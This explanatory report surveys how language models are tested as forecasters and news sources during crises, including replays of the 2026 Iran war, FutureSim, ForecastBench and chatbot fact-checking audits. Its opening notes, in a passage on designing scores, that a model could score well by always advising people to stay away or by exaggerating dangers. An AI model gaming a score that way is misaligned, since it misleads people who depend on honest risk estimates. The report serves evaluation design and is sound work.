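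Suppose testers decide that a false all-clear is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance of danger is *p*, telling the resident to go home has an expected harm of 20*p*, and telling them to stay away has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Going home is the better advice only when *p* is below 1/21, or about 5%.

The ratio can decide which model wins. Imagine 100 decision points, half of them dangerous. Model A gives 2 false all-clears and 5 false alarms. Model B always answers "stay away", so it gives 50 false alarms. At a ratio of 20, each false all-clear counts as much as 20 false alarms, so A gets 45 penalty points and B gets 50. At a ratio of 50, A gets 105 and B still gets 50, so B would rank higher even though it never lets anyone go home. Emergency managers should help choose the ratio before anyone sees the answers, and testers should publish the number of each type of error so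 that readers can apply a different ratio.

These penalties belong in the score for advice. If testers also applied them to probability forecasts, a model would score best by exaggerating every danger instead of reporting its actual estimates.

### Forty questions from one crisis

Forty questions about one fire give much less information than one question about each of forty fires. If the model misjudges the wind, it will probably also be wrong about the highway, the evacuation and the time of the all clear.

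Statisticians often describe this with the average correlation *ρ* between scores on questions from the same group. In each group, *m* questions give roughly the same precision as *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is 40 ÷ 12.7, or about three.

Treating questions about the same emergency as independent makes results look far more precise than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary by chance, for Anthropic models on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage of text. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while accounting for the shared passages gave 1.34, about three times as much.

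Miller's method compares groups with one another, so it doesn't work for a replay of a single emergency. With only one group, the formula gives a standard error even smaller than the ordinary one, because the scores' deviations from their own average cancel out and there is no second emergency to show how much scores vary from one to another. For 40 questions, it is about a sixth of the ordinary standard error.

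Even ten or twenty emergencies may be too few for the usual formulas. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For grouped questions, it proposes a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate and estimates how much those rates vary.

Repeated runs don't solve the problem either, because they reduce the randomness in the model's answers but not the uncertainty about whether this fire resembles others. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions are independent, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. Asking four times halves it, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

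FutureSim estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of its questions and runs and measuring how much the average varies. This is reasonable for 330 questions on many subjects, although some will still be related. In a set of crisis replays, testers should draw whole emergencies, with all their questions, so that the estimate reflects differences between emergencies.

Comparing two models on the same emergencies takes less data than measuring either one precisely, because an emergency that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the models are equally good, model A has only about a 1% chance of doing better than model B in at least nine of ten emergencies. But if A does better on 30 of 40 questions about a single fire, its whole lead could come from one correct guess about the wind.

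## What replays of recent events found

Two research teams have used dated news to replay recent world events to language models. Li, Li and Zhou's *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* covers eight days of the 2026 war in the Middle East, and *FutureSim* covers three months of world news. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, measured how forecasts changed when models read recent news before forecasting, without replaying events over time.

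### Eight days of war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel, US bases and Arab countries, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. Li, Li and Zhou replayed the news and stopped it at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, each tied to an event such as Qatar's halt to gas production. They tested five models whose training data ended before the war began: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-35B and a small version of Gemini 3.1.

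The researchers collected articles from 12 news organisations, starting on 1 February. The pool grew from 158 articles at the first moment to 1,787 at the last. For each moment, their software took the articles published before the event, put the newest first and cut each to at most 2,000 characters. It added articles to the prompt up to a limit of 480,000 characters, or about 120,000 tokens, and dropped the rest. The 158 articles at the first moment averaged about 1,500 characters. If later articles were as long, the last prompt had room for only about 310 of the 1,787, probably the last day or two of coverage.

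After giving the model the articles, the researchers asked it to analyse the situation, answer one question and give a probability. They repeated the five open questions at every moment, so each model gave 55 answers to those and 42 to the checkable questions, or 97 in total. They asked each question only once at any given moment, so the results don't show how much the answers vary by chance.

Because the articles stopped just before the event, the models often learned of it only from the question. At the first of two moments on 28 February, the question was whether Iran would retaliate for "the strikes", which most of the articles hadn't reported. GPT-5.4 and Gemini answered as if the strikes might still not happen. Qwen worked out from the wording that they had happened or were about to. It also described the articles as simulated news from the future, then decided to treat them as real.

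### How good were the forecasts?

The study's score is 1 minus the mean absolute error, a measure that rewards overconfidence. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects, at 0.79, and worst on escalation and political signals, both at 0.67. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that models are more reliable in economic settings than in politically ambiguous ones.

A program that gave the same forecast every time, without reading any news, might have matched the models. Answering 50% every time scores 0.50, and answering 100% every time scores the share of questions whose answer was yes. The study's appendix gives each model's score on each question but not the outcomes. The scores and quoted answers make 34 of the 42 outcomes fairly clear (24 yes and 10 no), but the other eight could be either. Answering 100% every time would therefore have scored between 24/42 and 32/42, or 0.57 to 0.76.

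Readers can also calculate Brier scores from the appendix without knowing the outcomes. A score of 0.35 means the forecast was 0.65 away from what happened, so its squared error is 0.65², or about 0.42. The table compares the models' averages with constant forecasts on both measures. The constant forecast with the best Brier score is the share of questions whose answer was yes, which nobody could have known in advance.

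| Theme | Questions | Models, published score | "Always 100%", same score | Models, Brier score | Best constant, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and military spillover | 13 | 0.74 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.09 | 0.18–0.21 |
| Escalation and other countries' involvement | 13 | 0.67 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.18 | 0.24–0.25 |
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 | 0.89–1.00 | 0.09 | 0–0.10 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 | 0.29–0.71 | 0.16 | 0.20–0.24 |
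| All | 42 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.13 | 0.18–0.24 |

All five models had better Brier scores than any constant forecast would. Kimi did best (0.11), followed by Gemini and Qwen (both 0.12), Claude (0.13) and GPT-5.4 (0.17). Some of this skill may not come from the news, since a model can guess without reading any articles that nuclear weapons probably won't be used. The researchers didn't check this by asking the questions without the articles.

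The table also weakens the conclusion about economics. The answer to at least eight of the nine economic questions was "yes", including whether attacks on tankers could make oil prices volatile. Forecasting 100% every time would have scored better than every model on that theme. The models most clearly beat a constant forecast on questions about the outbreak of the war, so the economic questions were probably easier.

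The lowest average for a single moment was 0.55, on 3 March, when nine countries were involved and Israel had sent ground forces into Lebanon. The next lowest was 0.61, on 6 March, after Iran apologised to its neighbours. These averages cover three and four questions, respectively. On 3 March the models split over whether Iran would increase its support for the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. Three models scored 0.68 or more on this question and two scored 0.15 or less, so it had a large effect on that day's average.

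The models scored lowest, averaging 0.18, on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Iran hadn't done so by the study's cutoff, but Gemini had put the chance at 95%. Claude described a formal withdrawal as unlikely in its quoted answer, yet its score implies a forecast of 66%. Withdrawing from "commitments" could include smaller steps, such as restricting inspections, so Claude may have been forecasting a different event from the one the researchers scored.

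Some models also gave forecasts that were hard to reconcile with each other. On 27 February, GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance of US strikes on Iran, but also a 60% chance that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Gemini gave 75% and 65%. Both models' forecasts gave weight to reports of progress in talks in Geneva. Claude gave 90% and 36%, and its reasoning was that the military build-up had become hard to reverse. Each question was asked in a separate conversation, so nothing required a model's answers to be consistent.

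Two days later the models gave different estimates of the chance that Britain would join the war directly. Gemini put it at 65% and cited opposition politicians demanding it. Claude put it at 18%, partly because the Royal Navy had no warships in the Gulf. Britain had not joined directly by the cutoff.

### Two possible leaks

Claude may have read news published after the moment it was supposed to forecast from. In its printed answer about Iranian retaliation, from the first such moment on 28 February, Claude wrote that Iran had already fired missiles at US bases in five countries and had named Mojtaba Khamenei supreme leader after his father's death. The study's table dates that appointment to 3 March, and he formally took office on 8 March. Claude gave retaliation a 95% chance, the highest of the five models, even though its answer described retaliation as having already happened.

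The most likely explanation is that a publisher had updated a news page. The researchers filtered articles by publication time but followed links to fetch the text, so a page published in February could have contained sentences added in March. Claude's output cites Fox News, one of the study's sources, for the report of the missile strikes.

Other explanations fit less well than an updated page. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data end in January 2026, so it can't have remembered these events. A guess might produce the son's name, but is unlikely to produce the five countries as well. The researchers might have printed an answer from a later moment by mistake, but Claude describes its articles as running from late January to late February. The other four models wrote as if the attack hadn't begun, which counts against the updated page because the study says they had the same input. They may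 have overlooked the passage.

A quoted answer from the second moment on 28 February also mentions the son's appointment, so the problem affects more than one answer. Moving a single forecast from 85% to 95% changes a model's overall score by only about 0.002, but nobody has counted how many answers drew on text written after the moment being replayed. Searching the February articles for reports of the appointment would be a good start.

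The second possible leak is in a question. On 27 February, before the attack, the researchers asked whether "the announcement of Operation Epic Fury" signalled the start of a broader conflict. Operation Epic Fury was the American name for the attack. President Trump ordered the surprise attack at 20:38 UTC that day, but the US military didn't announce the first strikes until about ten hours later, so the public probably didn't know the name yet.

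The researchers may have dated the moment by the order, which they could have learned about afterwards. A more innocent explanation is the time difference, since it was still 27 February in California when the military made its announcement. However, the strikes had begun by then, and another question set at the same moment asked whether they would happen. The problem affects only one question, because the models answered each question separately. They averaged 0.85 on that question, and without it their average for 27 February falls from 0.71 to 0.64.

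### When would the war end?

One of the five open questions was how the conflict would end and how long that would take. The researchers didn't score the answers, because the war was still going on when they wrote the paper. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April, 39 days after the first strikes. The table compares that date with the researchers' summaries of the forecasts.

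| | 27–28 February | 1–3 March | 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1–4 weeks | 1–3 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–8 weeks | 3–8 weeks | 6–12 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2–4 weeks | 4–8 weeks | 3–6 months |
| Qwen and Kimi | 2–6 weeks | 4–8 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| **Actual time to the ceasefire** | **5.6–5.7 weeks** | **5.1–5.4 weeks** | **4.7 weeks** |

The forecasts did not improve steadily as the models saw more news. Most predicted a longer war as the fighting spread. Gemini's forecast lengthened into the right range by early March, then went well past the ceasefire. Claude's last forecast was also too long, while GPT-5.4's were too short throughout. Only the range for Qwen and Kimi contained the right answer each time.

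The comparison is rough because some of the ranges refer to a pause in the fighting and others to a formal agreement, and because a four-week range is easy to hit. GPT-5.4 also expected the conflict to remain unresolved long after any pause, which can't be checked against a ceasefire date.

The models' arguments can also be checked against later events. Claude's argument on 6 March was that nobody in Iran had clear authority to negotiate. Gemini's was that local commanders' independence would make a ceasefire order hard to carry out. Kimi's response included the possibility of civil war. These arguments were plausible, but a ceasefire took effect 33 days later, and Mojtaba Khamenei was still supreme leader in the autumn.

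Li, Li and Zhou credit the models with "strategic realism" after reading their answers closely. They did so before they could know how the war would end, so the outcome couldn't bias their judgment. But they don't count how often a model reasoned well or badly, and the answers they found persuasive could still be wrong.

### Three months of daily news

The clock in FutureSim starts on 24 December 2025. On each simulated day the agent can search the news so far and submit or revise forecasts, then move the clock to the next day. When a question's date passes, the agent receives the answer and its score. The 330 questions have answers dated between 1 January and 28 March 2026, so the last four weeks overlap with the war.

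The archive holds 7.36 million articles from 141 sources in Common Crawl's news collection. About 244,000 of them arrive during the simulation. The agent runs in a closed software environment that has no web access and adds each day's articles only when the clock reaches that day. The search tool also blocks later dates. The model that matches articles to queries finished training in mid-2025, so it can't favor pages based on knowledge of 2026 events.

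The researchers first tried Brave, a commercial search service, with a date limit. When the simulated date was 30 January, Brave returned a page dated 9 January that named the medallists in an Olympic ski race held on 8 February.

A language model drafted the questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles, and filtering left about 3%. About half the questions concern diplomacy or war, and nearly a quarter concern sport. Only 14 are about disasters and accidents. The agent can list up to five possible answers to each question. One question was who would be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister. In one forecast, GPT-5.5 gave a 34% chance to Balendra Shah, who got the job. That was almost twice the chance it gave anyone else.

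GPT-5.5 did best overall, but its top answer was right for only 25% of the questions. The questions were hard because the researchers had removed any that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025. For 229 of the 330 questions, none of the four best agents ended with the right answer.

The agents' probabilities were worse. With their standard software, three agents (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus) had negative Brier skill scores, which means they did worse than if they had submitted nothing. Qwen's score was negative even though it forecast only 37% of the questions. DeepSeek often wasted probability on answers such as "no new appointment".

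The researchers then added structured notes, warnings about remaining input space and step-by-step forecasting advice. With these additions, the models that had started below zero finished above it. The test therefore measures both the model and the software around it. On FutureSim's project page, the researchers call their results a lower bound.

Even GPT-5.5 was overconfident. Of its roughly 248 wrong final answers, 27.4% had a probability of at least 0.5, and 9.1% had at least 0.75. Some confident mistakes are expected, since an event with a 75% chance fails to happen a quarter of the time, but GPT-5.5 made too many. About 23 of its wrong answers had a probability of 0.75 or more, and another 45 had between 0.5 and 0.75. If the probabilities were accurate, there should have been at least three right answers for every wrong one in the first group, and at least one for every wrong one in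 the second. That makes about 114 right answers, but GPT-5.5 had only about 82 in total.

### Old notes and old forecasts

A three-month run is too long to fit in a model's input, so the agents save notes in files. The researchers saw agents later treat the reasoning and lessons in these notes as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes. In a flood, an agent that wrote "the bridge is open" on Monday might still rely on that note on Wednesday.

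Three models all did worse, however, when the researchers stopped them from saving notes. The notes also helped agents keep a sensible estimate when a search returned only weak or old evidence. The researchers don't report how often notes caused a mistake.

Earlier forecasts can also hold an agent back. In another experiment, every agent started with Qwen3.6 Plus's poor first forecasts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved them by similar amounts, but none of the agents had reached a skill score of 0 by the end of the three months, even though the software repeatedly reported their negative scores to them.

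Four runs with GPT-5.5 separate the effect of new information from the effect of earlier forecasts:

| What GPT-5.5 could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Revise its forecasts through the three months as news arrived | 24.8% |
| Revise its forecasts with no news after the first day | 17.9% |
| Start afresh the day before each answer, with as many searches as it wanted | 31.2% |
| Start afresh the day before each answer, with articles from one search | About half of 31.2% |

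Daily news clearly helped the agent forecast. Without it, the agent kept revising its forecasts and grew more confident with no new evidence, until its skill score fell below zero. The agent gave better top answers when it started from scratch than when it revised, probably because it had no earlier forecast influencing it and only one question to work on. Its skill score hardly improved, though, so it still distributed probabilities badly across the possible answers.

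In a crisis replay, a model that does well in fresh conversations could fail to update its noon forecast when it has to follow a fire all day.

The researchers could compare GPT-5.5 with Polymarket traders on some questions. It moved ahead of them on the Super Bowl but did much worse on the Grammy awards and a British parliamentary by-election. On Nepal's prime minister, it followed the traders with a slight delay, partly because the archive has no social media posts. These few examples don't show which forecaster is better overall.

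The results date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Some of them, such as Claude Opus 5.5, could have learned the answers in training. FABench, which has questions from July, tested models including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and some models still trusted unofficial reports over newer official ones.

### When news makes a forecast worse

Karkar and Chopra tested whether recent news helps models forecast. They started with about 10,000 questions from forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025, and filtered out trivial ones such as a daily coin flip. They chose 150, with 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question twice, once without news and once with up to ten short news extracts from before the question's creation date. The search service sometimes returned articles from after that date, which the researchers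 removed.

Averaged over the four models, the share of correct yes/no answers changed as follows:

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

The news helped in some categories and hurt in others, with almost no effect overall. The differences are uncertain because, in a category of 25 questions, a single question changes the score by four percentage points. The drop in entertainment amounts to three or four questions per model.

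The examples show more clearly than the averages how news can make a forecast worse. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence. It switched to yes after reading headlines from April and May that such an increase was likely, but the tariffs didn't rise that far by the deadline. Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting. During the tsunami in Hawaii, the same error could have led a model to repeat a false report that officials had cancelled the warning.

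In a second example, the model gave too much weight to the latest headlines. It correctly forecast that the S&P 500 share index was unlikely to be above 6,050 on 13 June, then reversed its forecast after reading that the index was close to 6,000 and setting records. In a third, the model first took "MATS" to mean an academic program, then switched to the Mid-America Trucking Show because the news extracts were about that event. Place names could cause the same confusion in an emergency, since many counties and rivers share a name.

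The study doesn't count these errors, and its probability scores have a flaw. For GPT-4.1 on geopolitics without news, it reports 88% correct answers but a Brier score of 0.40. If a model always gives the answer it rates as more likely, a correct answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so with 88% correct the average can't exceed 0.34. The prompt used the word "confidence", which could mean confidence in the answer given, while the formula needs the probability of "yes". A "no" given with 90% confidence might have been scored as a 90% "yes". The accuracy figures don't have this problem.

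### Which findings recur

FutureSim seems to disagree with Karkar and Chopra about whether news helps, but the two studies supplied it differently. Karkar and Chopra gave their models ten extracts from one search, while FutureSim's agents could search again when the first results were poor. Limiting GPT-5.5 to a single search halved its accuracy. Together the studies suggest that a few headlines are a poor substitute for a proper search, so a replay that gives a model a handful of articles may underestimate how well a chatbot would do if it could search for itself.

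Models gave too much weight to prominent but weak evidence in more than one setting. Gemini's forecast about Britain and the tariff forecast both relied more on what people were talking about than on what governments had done. FABench's spacecraft example is similar. Researchers picked these cases, so they show that the error happens with different models and subjects, but not how often.

The war study also has examples of the opposite. Several models gave little weight to Iran's most extreme threats and predicted that it would aim mainly at military bases. Their answers also described the short war of June 2025 as a poor guide to this one. These observations come from a single war, as does the finding that the models' forecasts of its end moved later.

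Models also did best on different subjects in different studies. Economic questions had the highest scores in the war study, but in Karkar and Chopra's test, finance had the lowest accuracy without news and geopolitics had the highest. Predicting that a war in the Gulf will disturb oil prices is much easier than predicting whether a share index will be above a given number on a given Friday.

None of the three studies grades safety advice to the public. The war study included a question on 3 March about whether other countries would start evacuating their citizens from the region, but none about what those citizens should do. Every model put the chance that evacuations would start at 85% or more.

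## Live tests, and what a replay leaves out

The simplest way to keep an outcome from a model is to ask the model to predict it before anyone knows it. *FutureX* (2025) introduced one such test and argues that this is probably the only sound way to measure forecasting. Other live tests ask public chatbots about the day's news and compare the answers with published reports. These news tests capture parts of a chatbot's everyday behaviour that a replay misses.

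### From question to score

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes 500 new questions every two weeks for its test, ForecastBench. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates the other half from templates and public data, including share prices and records of armed conflict.

The software fixes the list ten days before the forecasts are due and records the price for each market question, which forecasters see with the question. The software then checks for outcomes every night, according to Epoch AI. A new AI system enters a preliminary ranking about ten days after it submits its forecasts, once at least 225 of the database questions have an outcome. It enters the main ranking after 50 days.

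FutureX takes its questions from 195 websites on subjects from politics to sport. Each question opens several days before its answer is due. The agents research it on the opening day, and the software stores their predictions. After the deadline, the software collects the outcome from the web and scores the predictions.

Prophet Arena is the closest of the three to a crisis replay, because models forecast the same event at several scheduled times. It adds 20 events a day from prediction markets, according to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025). A search agent built on GPT-4o collects news about each event, and every model gets the same news and the latest market prices. The models answer with probabilities and a short explanation, and the software saves both.

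### How models compare with people and markets

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting. In October 2025 the superforecasters were clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 to the best model's 0.101 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

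But the human forecasts date from July 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the institute comparing them with AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. Because the people and the newer AI systems answered different questions, the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the questions' difficulty.

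Market prices complicate the comparison further. A system can do well on market questions by repeating the price it sees. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post with public code, calculated what such copying would earn on ForecastBench's version of the Brier Index:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
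| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| The institute's own basic models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Three-quarters of the ranked entries scored no better than a copier. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price they had been given. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons.

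The last row of the table matters most for emergencies, because there is rarely a market on whether a particular road will flood tonight. Always answering 0.5 would score about 50, so the basic models had almost no skill without a market price. Systems with search tools should do better.

Metaculus offers a more recent comparison with people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from significant, whereas a year earlier the professionals had won by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

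FutureX has no comparable human result from 2026. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, ran several agents on its questions over three weeks in September. The agent built on Kimi K2.6 got the most answers exactly right, 85%, compared with 39% for random answers. The same paper includes 126 questions from Polymarket, on which a reference labelled "Human", apparently the market price, had a Brier score of 0.134. The best agent did worse, at 0.147, but with so few questions the gap could be chance.

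On Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues found that models took in new information more slowly than markets did as the outcome approached. In an emergency, a forecast is most useful in those last hours. Some members of the same team later used AI forecasts to bet on the prediction market Kalshi, and *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, 2026) reports a return of 80% in a month. Luck can explain much of a single month's return, and a profit shows only that the forecasts were better than the prices on the bets placed.

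Alexander (2026) concluded in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, which fits the ForecastBench and Metaculus results. Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Emergency managers ask these all the time, such as "If we open the dam's gates tonight, will the lower town flood?" They are hard to score because if the gates stay shut, nobody learns whether opening them would have flooded the town.

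### What live forecasting tests cost

The obvious drawback of live tests is the wait for results. A fire agency that entered a chatbot in a test like ForecastBench at the start of summer would wait 50 days for a full result, and the chatbot's developer might have replaced the model by then.

The questions also change from one round to the next, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. The superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in 2024, yet their published score on market questions fell by almost five points between April and August 2026. Dominus traced the fall to the scoring formula. ForecastBench takes the average difference between a forecaster's Brier score and the market's, adds the market's average Brier score over all questions, and converts the sum to an index:

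index = 100 × (1 − √(difference from the market + market's average))

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' difference from the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average Brier score | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The superforecasters' lead over the market stayed the same, but everyone's index fell because the pool of questions had become harder for the market to predict. A set of emergencies would have the same problem if one year brought slow river floods and the next brought flash floods.

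Live testers also get only one attempt. Liptay and colleagues point out that new information keeps appearing on the web, so a later run would be a different test. In their test on saved pages, the Grok 4.20 agent lost 117 of its 1,417 forecasts to technical failures. Those forecasts can still be rerun on the same pages, which would not be possible in a live test.

### Chatbots on the day's news

Forecasting tests are weak evidence of whether a chatbot can report what has already happened. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested this on six chatbots from 9 to 22 February 2026 (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Every day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's articles into 25 questions about specific details, such as which city had hosted a round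 of peace talks. Each question had five possible answers.

Over the 14 days this produced 2,100 questions. All six chatbots answered them in parallel, with web search on, typically within 24 hours of publication:

| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash's tiny lead over Grok means little, because Gemini also wrote the questions.

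The answer options helped all the chatbots. With web search off, the models still chose correctly 51% to 61% of the time, although the events came after their training cutoffs and random guessing would give 20%. The researchers measured the effect by asking the questions from one day in April both with and without options. Accuracy without options was 11–13% lower for the best systems and 16–17% lower on average. Someone asking about a road closure in an emergency doesn't get five options, so these lower results are the better guide, though they cover only one day.

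In over 70% of errors, the chatbot had found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. Search failures also explain the weakest results, which were in Hindi, with 79% accuracy compared with 89–91% for the other five services. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often gave different details. During a flood in northern India, a Hindi speaker might therefore get a figure for the whole state when the local paper had one for the district.

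Suzgun and colleagues then changed small facts in the questions, as a user might by misremembering the news. Models that had answered 88–96% of the normal questions correctly answered only 19–70% of the altered ones correctly. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. During an evacuation, a user might similarly ask, "Now that the evacuation is over, which road should I take home?" when the order is still in effect.

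Noticing the false premise was partly separate from finding the right answer. The model that noticed it most often, 80% of the time, ranked second in accuracy. The most accurate model noticed it 59% of the time but made up for this with better search. An evacuee needs the model to notice the false premise, because accurate directions home are dangerous while the evacuation is still in force.

### Before and after the fact-check

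BBC articles are easy to find and mostly reliable, but a crisis also produces false claims that nobody has corrected yet. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on such claims. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models the question just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

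In five months Full Fact listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some entries cover several models. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one corrected itself after the article was published. Grok also corrected itself about an AI-generated picture of the Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, but two Gemini models repeated the error. Five of the six later errors were repeats like this. The sixth was a new error, in which Grok withdrew a false quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he was not the mayor.

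Full Fact doesn't state how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI and Google objected that the testers had used a developer interface (an API), which can behave differently from the public apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google retested the claims only after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were probably already online, so its result is comparable to the second round of questions, not the first.

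NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) had more favourable results. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, on 15 false claims that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each claim, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true. In mid-July, NewsGuard staff typed all 30 questions into six popular chatbots. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six rejected the premise.

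Overall, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The first page of ordinary search results failed to challenge a falsehood more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often still. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed most of the time. Another NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* by Lin and Blachez (2026), found that ten Western chatbots failed at a similar rate, 24%, when asked about pro-China claims. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer.

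The results differ partly because the tests do:

| | Suzgun and colleagues | Full Fact | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Details in BBC articles | Doubtful claims, mostly about pictures and videos | False claims that states had spread |
| Timing | Usually within a day of publication | Just before the fact-check, then after it | Up to seven months after the claim appeared |
| Wording | Five options, plus a set with false premises | Neutral | Half neutral, half leading |
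| Result | 69–96% correct with options | 39 major errors, total unknown | About 75% debunked |

Timing probably explains much of the contrast between Full Fact and NPR. By July, other people had had months to debunk many of the claims NPR used, and a chatbot with web search could find their work. Full Fact asked its first question before its own correction existed. The false premises also differed. Suzgun and colleagues altered small details of real events, and such changes are easier to miss than a well-known piece of propaganda.

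NPR also marked answers strictly. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunk. Testers should mark safety advice just as strictly, because a frightened person may stop reading before reaching a caveat.

Publishing a live test can also make it less reliable for reuse. After NPR shared the failed queries, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Anyone who repeats those 30 questions will partly be measuring these fixes. Comparisons over longer periods have a similar problem, because the products change. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate of false information in NewsGuard's monthly test had doubled in a year. During that year, companies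 had made their chatbots decline fewer questions and had given them web access.

### One fake video, 312 answers

Grok answers users in public on X, so researchers can collect its answers without asking questions themselves. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* draws on about 450,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025. The lab used GPT-4.1 to pick out nearly 130,000 about the war.

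Part of the analysis follows one AI-generated video of a ruined airport, with more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. In different replies, it placed the airport in Tel Aviv, Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it described text that wasn't in the video.

X then attached a community note, a correction that users write and rate. In 31% of its replies before the note, Grok had accepted that the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though it still called the footage real in some replies.

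A test with one question an hour could have missed both the contradictions and the speed of the correction. But users chose the questions and their wording, so the 31% doesn't cleanly measure how Grok would answer one fixed question. It's also impossible to recover the answers Grok would have given in hours when no one asked.

### What the replay leaves out

A replay usually supplies the documents, so it doesn't test search, the stage at which chatbots fail most often. If over 70% of the errors in the February test came from search, a replay that gives each model the right bulletin would miss most of them. Suzgun and colleagues also found that different chatbots drew on noticeably different sources for the same events. Prophet Arena runs live but has the same limitation, because it gives every model the same news.

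Companies also add instructions that users don't see. Paleka and colleagues mention reports that the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app named the president who took office in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. Filters can also block an answer, and in NPR's test Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the queries. If no answer appears during a flood where people expect a warning, that is worth recording, and a replay through the API would never show it.

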